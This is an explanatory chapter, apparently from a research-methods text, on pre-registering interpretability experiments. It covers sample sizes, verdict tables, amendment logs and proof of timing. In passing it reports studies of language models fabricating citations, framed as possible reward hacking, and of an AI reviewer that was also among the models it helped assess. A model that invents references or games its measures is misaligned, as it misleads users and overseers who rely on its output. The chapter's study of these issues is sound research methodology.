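Clinical researchers still switch outcomes after registering them. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a chapter of an online textbook, recounts that Goldacre and colleagues found high rates of switching in trial reports, even in leading journals that endorse a standard against it. A plan with several metrics therefore has to rank them. F1000Research's *Registered Reports Stage One Study Protocol Template for authors* (2020) has authors state which outcomes are primary, which are secondary, and why. A plan with several methods has to rank those too. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner had registered one way of grouping a network's parts as the primary method, so readers can see that a different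 method did better than the primary one.

Teams can also register checks on the apparatus, so that they don't look for bugs only when a result is disappointing. Under Taylor & Francis's *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report*, referees consider whether a submission specifies enough "outcome-neutral" tests, including positive controls. Such a test must give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. Replacing the whole activation after layer 12 qualifies, because only the model's final conversion of activations into scores comes later. If the code works, the partner's scores must appear, whatever layer 7 does. Replacing the whole activation at layer 7 would be a bad check, because if it had no effect on the verb, the hypothesis would be false, but the team would record a broken experiment.

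### How many prompts are enough?

The sample size follows from the smallest effect and the significance level. With n prompts, the test statistic is the observed standardised effect multiplied by √n. If the true effect is d, the statistic varies around d√n with a standard deviation of about 1. The result is significant if the statistic exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. For an 80% chance of exceeding it, d√n has to lie 0.842 standard deviations above 1.645. Solving for n gives

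n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.3)² ≈ 68.7,

or 69 prompts. (The exact t-distribution adds one or two.) An 80% chance of detecting the effect, known as 80% power, is the minimum for confirmatory analyses in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*. The team's 80 prompts give it about 85%. A two-sided test would need 88 prompts for 80% power, and a smallest effect of 0.15 would need 275. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is why each has its own subject noun. Eighty prompts built from ten nouns would probably contain less information than that.

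Fixing the number of prompts also prevents the team from stopping when the results look favourable. If it tested after 40 prompts, stopped if the result was significant and otherwise tested again after 80, its false-positive rate would be about 8% instead of 5%. Asiaee points out that researchers usually summarise patching experiments with a single estimate, even though they may have monitored the evaluation as it ran or adapted it towards suspected failures. He proposes statistics that remain valid under this kind of monitoring. A team that wants to check its results early can register such a method.

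Testing more claims requires more prompts. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If the team tested layers 6, 7 and 8 and would accept a success at any of them, each test would have to pass at 1.67%, and 80% power would take 98 prompts instead of 69. Testing all 12 layers would take 135 prompts, and testing 1,000 neurons about 249, so the number of prompts rises slowly. However, the correction can be needlessly strict when many neurons carry similar information, because it doesn't account for overlap between tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the open problems for statisticians.

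### A verdict for every result

A decision rule that covers only success leaves the team free to decide afterwards what any other result means. PCI Registered Reports, which arranges peer review independently of journals, looks for "precise and exhaustive links" from the research question to the interpretation of different outcomes. PPLS Open Research's *Registered Reports* includes a design table with a column for those interpretations. The layer-7 team's possible verdicts are below, with the approximate chance of each if the swap has no effect and if the true effect is exactly 0.3.

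| Observed effect on 80 prompts | Verdict | Conclusion the team commits to | Chance if true effect is 0 | Chance if true effect is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | Supported | The swap weakens agreement more than random pushes do, by a worthwhile amount | under 1% | 50% |
| 0.19 to 0.30 | Detected, size unresolved | There is an effect, but the claim about its size remains open | 5% | 35% |
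| 0.11 to 0.19 | Inconclusive | The data fit both no effect and the smallest effect that counts | 11% | 11% |
| −0.19 to 0.11 | Null | The claim fails, because the data rule out an effect of 0.3 | 79% | 5% |
| −0.19 or less | Reversed | The claim fails; any explanation of the reversal needs new prompts | 5% | almost 0 |
| Any, if an apparatus check fails | Not tested | The run counts neither for nor against the claim | – | – |

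The boundary at 0.19 is the smallest effect that reaches significance with 80 prompts. The boundary at 0.11 is 0.3 minus 0.19. When the measured effect is below 0.11, the upper end of its plausible range (a one-sided 95% limit) is under 0.3.

Under this rule, if the true effect is exactly 0.3, the team has an 85% chance of a significant result but only a 50% chance of "supported", because about half of all estimates fall below the true value. The true effect would have to be about 0.39 for an 80% chance of "supported". A "supported" verdict also doesn't prove that the true effect is at least 0.3, because an estimate of 0.31 would be enough, even though the lower limit would then be about 0.12.

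The null verdict depends heavily on the sample size. With only 20 prompts, an observed effect of zero would still have an upper limit of 0.39. The team couldn't rule out 0.3, so it could keep believing its hypothesis despite finding no effect.

A reversed result would mean that the swap protects the agreeing verb, relative to random pushes. The team might then be tempted to say that the direction suppresses number information and that this was roughly what it had originally meant. The row for reversals uses a second one-sided test in the opposite direction. This doesn't increase the chance of false support, because a reversal can only count against the claim.

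The "not tested" verdict keeps a broken run from being counted as evidence. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, marks a registered prediction "unscoreable" if the instrument or intervention fails a validity check, and never converts that verdict into a pass or a failure.

A verdict must also state its scope. *How to Write a Verdict Statement*, an unsigned online guide from Mechanistic Validity, gives a worked example about verb agreement in GPT-2 small. A component in layer 8 of 12 scores 0.48 on a swap test, but nobody has computed the score for random vectors or an untrained model, so the verdict is only "causally suggestive (pending baselines)". The statement ends with a list of what the researchers did not test, including other model sizes and other families of prompts. The layer-7 team's list would include other models, other layers,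 and meaningful directions such as one for tense. The guide is written for existing results, but a team can write most of this list before the run.

### Three published templates

Most existing forms were made for other kinds of research, so an interpretability team has to adapt them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' form for language technology experiments has nine questions. Researchers state their hypotheses, the independent and dependent variables, how they will measure the outcome, whether there is more than one condition, the parameter settings, the data and how they will split them, why they chose those data, and how they will analyse the results.

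The question about why is useful, though easy to skip. To answer it, the layer-7 team would have to explain that "cabinets" stands between "key" and the verb so that the model can't succeed just by copying the number of the nearest noun. But the nine questions don't cover the smallest effect that counts, or what a null result would mean. The general-purpose AsPredicted form, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce, adds questions about exclusions and sample size. Their separate list for error analysis covers how many judges will assess the outputs, whether they are trained, and how the researchers will measure the judges' reliability. Interpretability researchers could use those questions in studies where people judge what a feature responds to.

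Hofman and colleagues split their form into two phases. Before training any model, researchers register the research question, variables, data, any filtering, metrics and baselines. After training and choosing a model, but before opening the test data, they register the model, disclose any earlier access to those data, and list changes to their earlier answers. The layer-7 plan resembles the second registration, because the team had already found its direction. A registration written before the search would have shown whether grammatical number was the original target or just the property that worked.

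In 90-minute sessions, Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students apply the form to the depression data, which had 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Where the form called for a decision, several students at first listed options they might try. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and others struggled to decide how to fill in missing values. Hofman and colleagues thought that, without the form, several would likely have tried both kinds of model and used the training results to choose. Another student registered filling in missing values with the mean, and kept to that plan even after deciding that the mode would be better.

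In the interviews, the six students said what they would do if accuracy on the test data was lower than expected. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for instance to try new settings or combinations of features, which could invalidate the final figure if they didn't fully report it. Two of those three had praised the form. Five of the six students saw some benefit in it, and several said it would discourage the machine-learning equivalent of p-hacking. These were hypothetical answers from six students in one department, so they can't show how common these habits are. But a form on its own evidently doesn't teach people why they should open test data only once.

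The third template, which Bugaud calls Predict–Intervene–Validate in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, was designed for claims about mechanisms inside networks. In the first stage, researchers derive a prediction that could fail, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on networks they haven't used before. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls and at several strengths. Finally, they freeze all the settings and check whether the claim still holds under conditions unlike the original ones.

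Bugaud's demonstration concerns simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The proposed mechanism is a set of dimensions in that state that don't vary with the input. In the first stage, researchers register a "certificate". In a companion paper, *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud uses that word for a region of internal states where the network's answer is always positive and which the network can't leave, whatever it reads next. For example, a network might have to report whether "ab" has appeared anywhere in a string. If it enters such a region when it reads "ab", its answer will remain correct however long the string gets.

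On 300 newly trained networks, the blind prediction ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At Bugaud's registered cutoff, 97.8% of the networks the prediction flagged were positive, and it flagged 92.0% of all positives. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds.

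The 13 rejections are good evidence that the thresholds were not trivially easy to pass, but they don't by themselves show that the two surviving hypotheses are true. If each false hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, two or more of 15 false hypotheses would pass about 17% of the time. The intervention results make luck an unlikely explanation for the mechanism Bugaud reports, but another team that registers 15 hypotheses should correct for the number tested or retest the survivors on new networks.

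The main difference from the layer-7 plan is the unit of evidence. Bugaud counts networks because the claim is about a population of them, and derives guidelines for how many each stage needs. The layer-7 team counts prompts because its claim is about one network, and because training many 12-layer language models would take far more compute than training many small recurrent networks.

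## What may a design review change in a hypothesis?

The layer-7 team has a frozen plan that gives a verdict for every possible result, and it hasn't yet run the swap on the 80 test prompts. Suppose a reviewer reads the plan and concludes that the hypothesis is badly stated. The team would be foolish to run a test it no longer believes in, but if it rewrites the hypothesis, readers will want to know whether the new version still counts as a prediction.

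### Who reviews a design

The most formal kind of design review is the first stage of a registered report, where referees can ask for changes before any results exist. The 2020 NeurIPS workshop worked this way.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the arguments for and against such reviews as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The advocate says that early feedback improves methods and prevents misleading experiments, which use more computing as models grow. The sceptic answers that experiments in language technology are quick, and that the review saves computing but takes up reviewers' time. The advocate replies that commenting on a short plan takes little time, and that the same reviewers will later review the finished paper faster. Both have a point, but weeks of refereeing are hard to justify for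 every run of a patching experiment that takes an afternoon.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes four registered experiments on why language models invent references. One group of its 900 questions was meant to ask for well-known sources that could have been in the models' training data, so every source had to date from before 2023. The third round of review by an internal design panel led Naboulsi to enforce that limit on the court cases, 45 of which were too recent. Naboulsi replaced them with older cases drawn at random from the same pool before any model had answered a question.

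The third option is to ask a language model, which takes minutes and which a team can repeat as often as it likes.

### Six kinds of change

Reviewers' requests range from tidying a sentence to abandoning the idea. The table applies six of them to the layer-7 plan.

| Change | Example in the layer-7 plan | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | "Weakens agreement" becomes "reduces the gap between the two verbs' scores", which is already the registered metric | Every result keeps its verdict |
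| Missing outcome added | An early draft has no verdict for a reversed effect, and the team adds one | The team can no longer decide afterwards what a reversal means |
| New control | Pushes along a direction for verb tense join the random pushes | Success is harder, and more specific to number |
| Narrower scope | The prediction covers only nouns that the team didn't use to find the direction | The claim covers fewer cases |
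| New threshold or direction | The smallest effect that counts drops from 0.3 to 0.2, or the team predicts stronger agreement instead of weaker | Some results change verdict; at 0.2, the test needs 155 prompts for 80% power instead of 69 |
| Different hypothesis | The subject noun's own position carries the number, not the last word before the verb | The old test no longer bears on the claim, so the team writes a new plan |

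Teams tend to describe larger changes as clarifications. A simple check is to compare the verdict each possible result would get under the old and new versions of the hypothesis. If any verdict differs, the change is more than a clarification.

Narrowing the scope can seem cautious but remove an inconvenient test. Naboulsi had expected to leave the court-case questions out of the main analysis, partly because they had been left out of an earlier stage of the project, when citations to case law were hard to verify. But one of the first experiment's five registered tests was about court cases, and leaving them out would have deleted it just before anyone read its result. Naboulsi therefore kept the questions and reported the weakness of the checks as a limitation.

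### Who knew what

All six changes are legitimate before the data exist. Whether the amended hypothesis is still confirmatory depends on what people knew when they changed it.

Suppose the team is choosing between two versions of its test, on separate sets of prompts, and the swap does nothing in either. Each version has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the team picks one without knowing any results, the chance of a false positive is still 5%, whatever its reason for choosing. If it runs both and reports the better result, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Naboulsi quotes the same figure for a mistake in an early draft of a plan, which would have coded a model's training stage in two ways and reported whichever result was significant. The true figure was probably lower, because both codings used the same data. The corrected plan required both results to be significant.

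An amended hypothesis is still confirmatory if nobody who shaped the change had seen results that would help them guess how the test will come out. This is true whether a referee, a colleague or the team itself asked for the change.

Early results can shape an amendment by influencing which one the team chooses. If a reviewer who has seen no results proposes three amendments, a team that has seen early results might still adopt the one most likely to succeed. Early results can also shape an amendment when the team describes them to a colleague, who then suggests a convenient hypothesis that only appears to be independent.

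The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues worries that pre-registration loses its benefit if researchers update their plans too often. Ten changes made without seeing the results give the same false-positive rate as one. But each change gives anyone who has seen some results another chance to steer the plan, and readers have to trust that nobody did.

### The layer-7 prediction, narrowed

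The team's reviewer objects that 60 of the 80 test nouns also appear in the 500 sentences the team used to compute its number direction. The direction might therefore be a blend of differences specific to those nouns, such as "keys, not key" and "dogs, not dog", with nothing in it that applies to nouns in general.

A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose layer 7 has a separate direction for every noun, at right angles to the others. The activation along a noun's direction is −1 if the noun is singular and +1 if it is plural. Later layers add the values along these directions and choose "is" if the total is negative and "are" if it is positive. This model has no general direction for grammatical number.

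Suppose the team's sentences contain ten nouns, equally often in the singular and the plural. The average plural activation minus the average singular one is 0.2 along each of the ten directions, so the team's "number direction" points equally along all ten. If the team takes a sentence about a key and replaces its value along the number direction with the value from the sentence about keys, each of the ten values rises by 0.2. The total goes from −1 to +1, and the model switches to "are". But if "lamp" is not among the ten nouns, the difference between "lamp" and "lamps" is at right angles to the team's direction, and the same swap has no effect. A test that used only the ten nouns would therefore succeed even though the hypothesis is false.

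So the team replaces the 60 overlapping nouns, checks the nouns in its reserve, and predicts an effect on unseen nouns only. Its exploration involved only nouns from the 500 sentences, and it hasn't run the swap on any test prompt, so nobody has evidence about how unseen nouns will behave. The amended prediction is narrower than the original but riskier, because the noun-by-noun explanation now implies that the swap will fail.

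Here the team should replace the original prediction. Both explanations predict success on familiar nouns, so success there would no longer support the claim. The team can still test familiar nouns as an exploratory analysis.

Testing both versions makes sense when success on either would be worth reporting. Perhaps the team also wants a tool for correcting the model's grammar on a fixed vocabulary, for which familiar nouns are enough. It then has two chances of a false positive, and Bonferroni's correction sets the threshold for each test at 2.5%. The number of prompts for 80% power becomes

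n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / 0.3)² ≈ 87.2,

or 88 in each group and 176 in total.

If the team will claim success only when both tests pass, it doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because an extra requirement can't make a false success more likely. But the requirement does reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. With 80 prompts in each group and a true effect of 0.3 in both, each test has about an 85% chance of a significant result, but the chance that both are significant is about 72%.

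If only the test on familiar nouns succeeds, the team has to have registered a test of the difference to claim that the direction works better on them. With 80 prompts, an effect has to reach about 0.19 to be significant, so an effect of 0.20 on familiar nouns would pass and one of 0.17 on unseen nouns would fail, although the two are nearly equal. Detecting a difference of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 138 prompts per group.

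### When somebody has already seen something

Reviewers and authors often know something about the likely result. An amendment can still be valid in that case, but its status depends on whether the test data are new to them.

A reviewer who knows the literature might recommend registering layer 8 because another group found grammatical number there in the same model. If that group used the same 80 prompts and the same swap, the team will only be repeating a known result. If the group used different prompts, the team's results on its own 80 could still refute the claim that layer 8 carries number in this model.

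A language model used as a reviewer was probably trained on published work about GPT-2 small, and the team can't find out exactly what it learned. It is safer to treat the model like a reviewer who knows the literature.

A hypothesis is post hoc if researchers chose it after seeing the results, even if they can cite an earlier paper that proposed it. Søgaard and colleagues discuss a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. Their sceptic asks what would have happened if the researchers had cited an earlier paper that proposed this. The study would have looked confirmatory because the hypothesis was older than the data, even if the researchers had gone looking for that paper only after seeing their result. A referee who supplies the citation at that stage doesn't make the hypothesis any less post hoc.

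The same dialogue has an example that applies to a review held after a pilot. Hippocrates is studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could form his hypotheses by examining one soldier, register them, and test them on the other nine. If he instead examined all ten before registering his hypotheses, he would have no fresh data and would have to test them on the same soldiers.

The layer-7 team might similarly run a pilot on 20 prompts that are not among the 80. If the pilot shows only that the code runs and that the unaltered model picks the right verbs, the review can go ahead as if there had been no pilot. If it shows how large the swap's effect is, anyone who has seen that figure may be influenced by it when they amend the prediction. The team can still test the amended prediction on the 80 untouched prompts, but it can't include the 20 in that test, since reusing them would raise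 the false-positive rate.

Testing on fresh data doesn't solve the problem of unreported hypotheses. In the dialogue, Hippocrates starts with two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of rational thought. His preliminary look favours the second, and he registers only that one. Even if he then tests it fairly, his readers never learn that the first did badly. A team that amends a hypothesis after a pilot should keep a record of the abandoned prediction and the pilot result that led to the change.

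A rule written after seeing some of the results can also be harmless if it makes the author's claim harder to support. Naboulsi trained a probe to tell fabricated citations from real ones using a language model's activations. It gave a random fabricated citation a higher score than a random real one about 89% of the time. The registered plan required it to beat a second probe, which measured only how difficult each question was. Naboulsi wrote the detailed rule for scoring this difficulty probe after seeing the 89%, but before running the comparison. The rule scored the difficulty probe in whichever direction made it look better, and it still reached only 52%. A reader has little reason to suspect that the rule favoured Naboulsi's claim, but Naboulsi did not choose it blind and records the order of events for that reason.

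Sometimes the review comes after all the results. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had one language model write tests for a program and a second model, the critic, add tests to catch planted bugs that the first model's tests had missed. The experiment compared a critic from the same company as the first model with one from a different company. When other language models reviewed the finished manuscript, they pointed out that each arm had started from a separately written set of tests. Those sets varied widely. On one program, five sets written by the same model caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 bugs. Any difference between the critics' results could therefore have come from differences in the starting tests.

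Otterson registered a second experiment rather than weaken the wording and publish, and he did so before writing the code to run it. This time every arm continued from the same frozen set of tests, with five repetitions on each of four programs. The first experiment had found no difference between the critics. In the second, the share of remaining bugs caught was 18 percentage points higher with the critic from the other company, although most of that gap came from a single repetition. Otterson and the reviewers had seen the first experiment's results, but the second experiment's data didn't exist when he registered it, so its test was confirmatory. The first experiment stayed in the paper.

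### A rule that could not fail

Naboulsi's experiments also include a case where the first attempt at an amendment made the plan worse. The work is mostly behavioural, based on what models write in answer to different prompts, but the same mistake is easy to make in an interpretability plan.

One experiment tested whether asking models for citations makes them invent some. Since longer answers have more room for invented references, Naboulsi compared a prompt that requested at least two citations with a prompt that requested a long answer and did not mention sources. Let Δ be the percentage of answers with a fabricated citation under the first prompt minus the percentage under the second. The registered rule covered a Δ of +5 points or more, which would support the claim that the request itself matters, and a Δ between −5 and +5, but it did not cover a Δ of −5 or below.

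Then an exploratory pilot on a different model pointed towards the missing case. Compared with the bare question, the request for a long answer multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by 6.25, and the request for citations multiplied them by only 2.79. Naboulsi drafted an amendment to fill the gap:

| Value of Δ | Verdict in the first draft | Verdict in the final amendment |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points or more | The request for citations matters | The request for citations matters |
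| Between −5 and +5 | Open until there are more data | Not supported |
| −5 points or less | Evidence of a broader form of reward hacking | The claim loses; length may explain the effect |

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent. Under the first draft, no result could have counted against the thesis. Reviewers rejected that draft in two adversarial passes, and the final version stated explicitly that a strongly negative Δ would count against the thesis.

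The amendment also had to specify how to calculate Δ. On the pilot data, a statistical model gave about −2 points, while subtracting the raw rates gave about −7. Those figures fall in different rows of the table, so choosing the formula after seeing the results would have decided the verdict. Naboulsi registered the model-based calculation.

Naboulsi knew from the pilot which outcome to worry about, and the first draft shows the temptation this created. The final amendment is still credible because no results on this comparison existed for the twelve models in the main experiment, and because the new rule counted a result in the pilot's direction as a loss for the thesis. Δ turned out to be +28 points with a correction to the citation checks and +13 without it, so nobody needed the new row.

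A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by inventing a result for every row of the verdict table and asking what the team would then conclude about its claim. If the team would keep the claim whatever the result, the experiment doesn't test it.

### Language models as reviewers

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge experiment plans, using 1,858 pairs of proposals. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was a copy with one methodological flaw added. The edit typically changed about 2% of a 1,050-word text. A model had to pick the sounder proposal twice, once with the pair in each order. Anthropic's Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

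A design reviewer usually sees only one plan. When the models scored each proposal separately, even the best model, Opus 5, gave the sound one the higher score 68.8% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures could be too low for ordinary plans, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, and their human checkers estimated that only 86% of the pairs contained a valid flaw. The figures could also be too high, because real plans may have several interacting problems.

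When comparing two designs, models sometimes preferred the flawed one because it was more specific, more openly described or closer to common practice. A pre-registration is meant to be specific and openly described, so a model may approve a bad one for the wrong reasons. Accuracy on the harder pairs improved when the experimenters told the models that one design had a flaw, and improved further when they named the type of flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a metric that doesn't match the claim. A team doesn't know which type of flaw its own plan has. It could ask about each type in turn, but that might also produce more false alarms.

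Code review provides some evidence on false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often a language model flagged faulty programs that had already passed their visible tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of them and eight independent readings together flagged 30.0%, but those eight also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. If design review is similar, repeating it will turn up more real flaws and more false alarms, and a team that acts on every objection will make some needless changes.

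Dong is also unusually frank about how language models reviewed the project's reports. Anthropic's Claude, working as an AI agent, designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then checked each report against the raw records. These reviews covered finished reports, so they aren't direct evidence of how well a model reviews a design, but they do show what a long exchange between an author and a model reviewer looks like.

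Eight of the studies passed review after 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 rounds, and the main study passed after 21. In every case, the reviewer still found something substantive in the second-to-last round. The reviewer was good at recomputing results but less reliable at interpreting them. By recomputing, it found that one analysis had misread the data of two models, and that another had wrongly excluded a case, which changed an effect from 29.0 to 28.1 points.

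Neither the reviewer nor the automated checks caught the worst error. In one study, the models had examined the wrong program in 384 readings. The automated checks passed because they tested whether the program was identical across conditions, and every condition had the same wrong program. The AI agent running the study eventually discovered the error when it noticed that a program on a rating sheet gave the answer that the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

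The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, wasn't independent either. It was one of the models the project evaluated and had helped produce some of the labels, so Dong advises readers to treat the results that rank it as self-assessed. The review prompts also told it in advance what each report claimed. Dong tried one review with the figures withheld, but two of the files it was given to check contained them. That review found six substantive problems that six earlier rounds had missed, but nobody ran an ordinary seventh round for comparison, so the change of prompt may not be the reason.

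Using a model from another company as the reviewer helps only partly. Otterson cites research suggesting that language models increasingly make the same errors, which would make a second model miss some of the first one's mistakes. In his own project, though, one such review found the uneven starting points. An earlier adversarial review, of the completed analysis, found that an apparently overwhelming difference between the two companies' models (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶) was an artefact of a limit on output length, which had cut off the wordier model's replies. These are only two successes from one project, and no one knows how many errors the same reviewers missed.

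Repeated review creates problems of its own. Dong reports that in most of the later refusals, the reviewer objected to a repair from the previous round rather than to the original study. Dong writes, "A fix written to satisfy a reviewer is itself an unreviewed claim." Naboulsi's first amendment was such a fix, written to fill a real gap.

The layer-7 team's new noun list also needs to be reviewed. Suppose that "key" was in the 500 sentences and that the team picks "donkey" as an unseen replacement. Language models process text in fragments, and this one may split "donkeys" into "don" and "keys", which would put a familiar noun back in the test. Nobody could tell this from the reviewer's original objection or the team's answer to it.

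## How should the plan and its amendments be recorded?

If the layer-7 team notices the problem with "donkeys" in time and picks another noun, it will have three versions of its prompt list. Readers of the finished paper will want to know what changed between versions, which they can see from a log of amendments. They will also want a reason to believe that all three versions existed before the team ran the swap, and that depends on whether anyone outside the team can confirm the dates.

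### What proves that a plan came first

A file's own date doesn't prove to an outsider when the file was saved. The date comes from the computer's clock, and anyone can reset the clock or edit the date.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has managed to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, but people can do it with MD5, an older method that is therefore unsuitable here. If a team publishes a SHA-256 hash of its plan in May and the plan itself in September, readers can recompute the hash and check that the text is the same.

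A hash contains no date, however, so the date has to come from wherever the team published it. A hash also can't show that there was only one plan. The layer-7 team could publish the hashes of two plans, one predicting that the swap weakens agreement and the other that the swap strengthens it, and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true. Publishing the plan itself avoids this problem.

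Hashes are more useful for material that has to stay private, such as sealed test prompts. Naboulsi withheld most of the 900 questions about citations to keep them out of future models' training data, but put a hash of the question file in the public registration. A reviewer who asks for the file can use the hash to check that it is the registered one.

Many research teams keep their plans in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier computed from its contents and from the identifier of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the identifiers of all the later ones. An author can still rebuild all the commits with different text and dates, because the dates come from the author's computer, and then overwrite the copy on the server. People will notice only if they kept an earlier copy or wrote down an old identifier.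 *Multi-Stage Registration*, a blog post by Goos that recommends Git for registering research, is therefore too strong in claiming that nobody can alter what they registered on a platform like GitHub without deleting the whole repository.

When researchers push (send) commits to a server, the hosting company records when it received them. This record is outside evidence of the date for as long as the company keeps it. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) is better because it both dates the text and preserves it.

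Even a registry shows only that the plan existed by a certain date, not that the experiment hadn't already been run. In a clinical trial, most of the patients may enrol months after registration, so their results can't exist beforehand. But anyone can run a language model whose weights are public, so the layer-7 team could have tried the swap on its 80 prompts the evening before it registered. To rule that out, the test has to use something that didn't exist at registration. The team could register a plan to train a new network, using next Saturday's lottery numbers as the random seed. Training would take little compute for small recurrent networks like Bugaud's but a lot for a 12-layer language model. Using the lottery numbers to draw 80 prompts from a larger pool would take almost no work and would stop the team from choosing favourable prompts, but the team could still have tested the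 whole pool in advance.

### Committed on Tuesday, pushed on Wednesday

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, a single-author preprint, is about predicting loan defaults rather than interpretability, but it documents its own registration in unusual detail. Tan kept the plans in a project repository. An appendix lists when Tan committed each one locally and when the hosting service received it:

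| Design (July 2026, times in UTC) | Committed | Pushed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 6 July, 03:57 | 6 July, 16:02 | 12 h 5 min |
| First amendment | 6 July, 12:27 | 6 July, 16:02 | 3 h 35 min |
| Network conditioned on economic data | 6 July, 16:01 | 6 July, 16:02 | 1 min |
| Four follow-on studies | 7 July, 14:15 | 8 July, 04:58 | 14 h 43 min |
| Replication on a second mortgage portfolio | 8 July, 04:58 | 8 July, 04:58 | under 1 min |
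| Pandemic-era loans | 10 July, 19:10 | 11 July, 16:45 | 21 h 35 min |

Tan acknowledges that the main analyses of the pandemic-era loans and some of the follow-on analyses ran before the push. The only evidence that the plan came before those analyses is the local chain of commits. Nothing suggests that Tan rebuilt the chain, but an outsider can't rule it out. Tan had also intended to register the pandemic study on the OSF but dropped the idea before running any analyses.

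The first two rows have a similar problem, which the appendix doesn't mention. Tan writes that each amendment responded to the verdict before it. If so, at least some results of the original design existed by 12:27, when Tan committed the first amendment, but the server didn't receive the original design until 16:02. The first amendment's results must also have existed by 16:01. Readers can work this out only because Tan published both sets of times.

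The replication on the second mortgage portfolio has the cleanest record, and it produced what Tan calls the confirmed effect size. After seeing a result on two training seeds, Tan extended it to five. The appendix lists this extension as not pre-registered and gives no times for it.

Pushing the plan to the server takes one command, so a team has little reason to delay it. The script that runs the experiment could first check that the server has the plan.

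Naboulsi's records have a different weakness, which is that a reader without access to a private repository can confirm the date of the original plan but mostly has to trust the dates given for the later amendments. The OSF dates the original plan to 27 May 2026. The commit that froze it is in the repository that Naboulsi keeps private because its history contains the withheld questions. The public repository is a snapshot with a new history. Naboulsi offers reviewers access to the private one and publishes a hash for checking what they receive.

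### One entry in the log

An amendment log needs a few fixed fields. The layer-7 team's entry for its new nouns might look like this (the dates are invented, like the rest of the example):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 1 |
| Date | 12 May 2026, 14:20 UTC; pushed at 14:22 |
| Old text | "80 test prompts, each with its own subject noun and a partner that differs only in the subject's number" |
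| New text | The old text, plus: "No subject noun in the test set or the reserve appears in the 500 sentences used to compute the number direction. The prediction covers only such unseen nouns." |
| Reason | 60 of the 80 nouns appear in those sentences, so a set of noun-specific directions could produce the predicted effect |
| Who asked | A colleague who reviewed the plan and had seen no results |
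| Evidence at that moment | Exploratory results on nouns from the 500 sentences; nobody had run the swap on a test prompt, a reserve prompt or any unseen noun |
| Tests affected | The primary test. The metric, the smallest effect that counts, the number of prompts and the verdicts stay the same. Any test on familiar nouns is now exploratory |
| Resulting status | Confirmatory, for unseen nouns only |

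The entry quotes the old and new wording in full so that readers can check whether the change alters the verdict on any possible result. A summary such as "Clarified the noun criteria" would not let them do that. The entry on evidence should name the runs that existed, because "no results seen" can mean either that nobody had run anything or that somebody had run a pilot and didn't think it counted.

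Nobody edits an entry once it is in the log. If a team member then spots "donkeys", the team records the replacement noun in entry 2, with its own date and account of the evidence. If nobody spots it until after the swap has run, replacing the noun is a deviation, and the team reports the result with and without that prompt. One prompt in 80 will rarely change the verdict, but the team shouldn't decide how to treat it based on whether it does.

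The old files stay too. When Naboulsi replaced 45 court cases that were too recent, the original question file remained in the private repository with its own hash, so a reviewer can compare the two files to see which questions changed.

### What Naboulsi knew, amendment by amendment

Naboulsi's log has 14 numbered amendments, and its last column gives the evidence in hand when Naboulsi wrote each one. Five of them show the range:

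| No. | Date (2026) | Change | Evidence in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 May | Replace recent court cases | No model had answered a question |
| 8 | 7 June | Accept legal citations without a title | 34 such citations had failed to load |
| 12 | 11 August | Recheck citations that an automatic check had accepted as real | A check by hand had found 8 of 20 to be fabricated; the main analysis had not run |
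| 13 | 6 September | Disclose that 12 of 23 registered models had run, and add three | One main result, a null, was known |
| 14 | 1 October | Drop a planned method for computing confidence intervals | The method would have taken about 19,200 hours of computing, added up over all the parallel processes; the analysis with the three extra models had not run |

Most of the 14 are minor technical repairs like number 8, and the column lets a reader pass over those quickly and concentrate on 12 and 13. (Number 10, the rewritten rule for a negative result, also deserves attention.)

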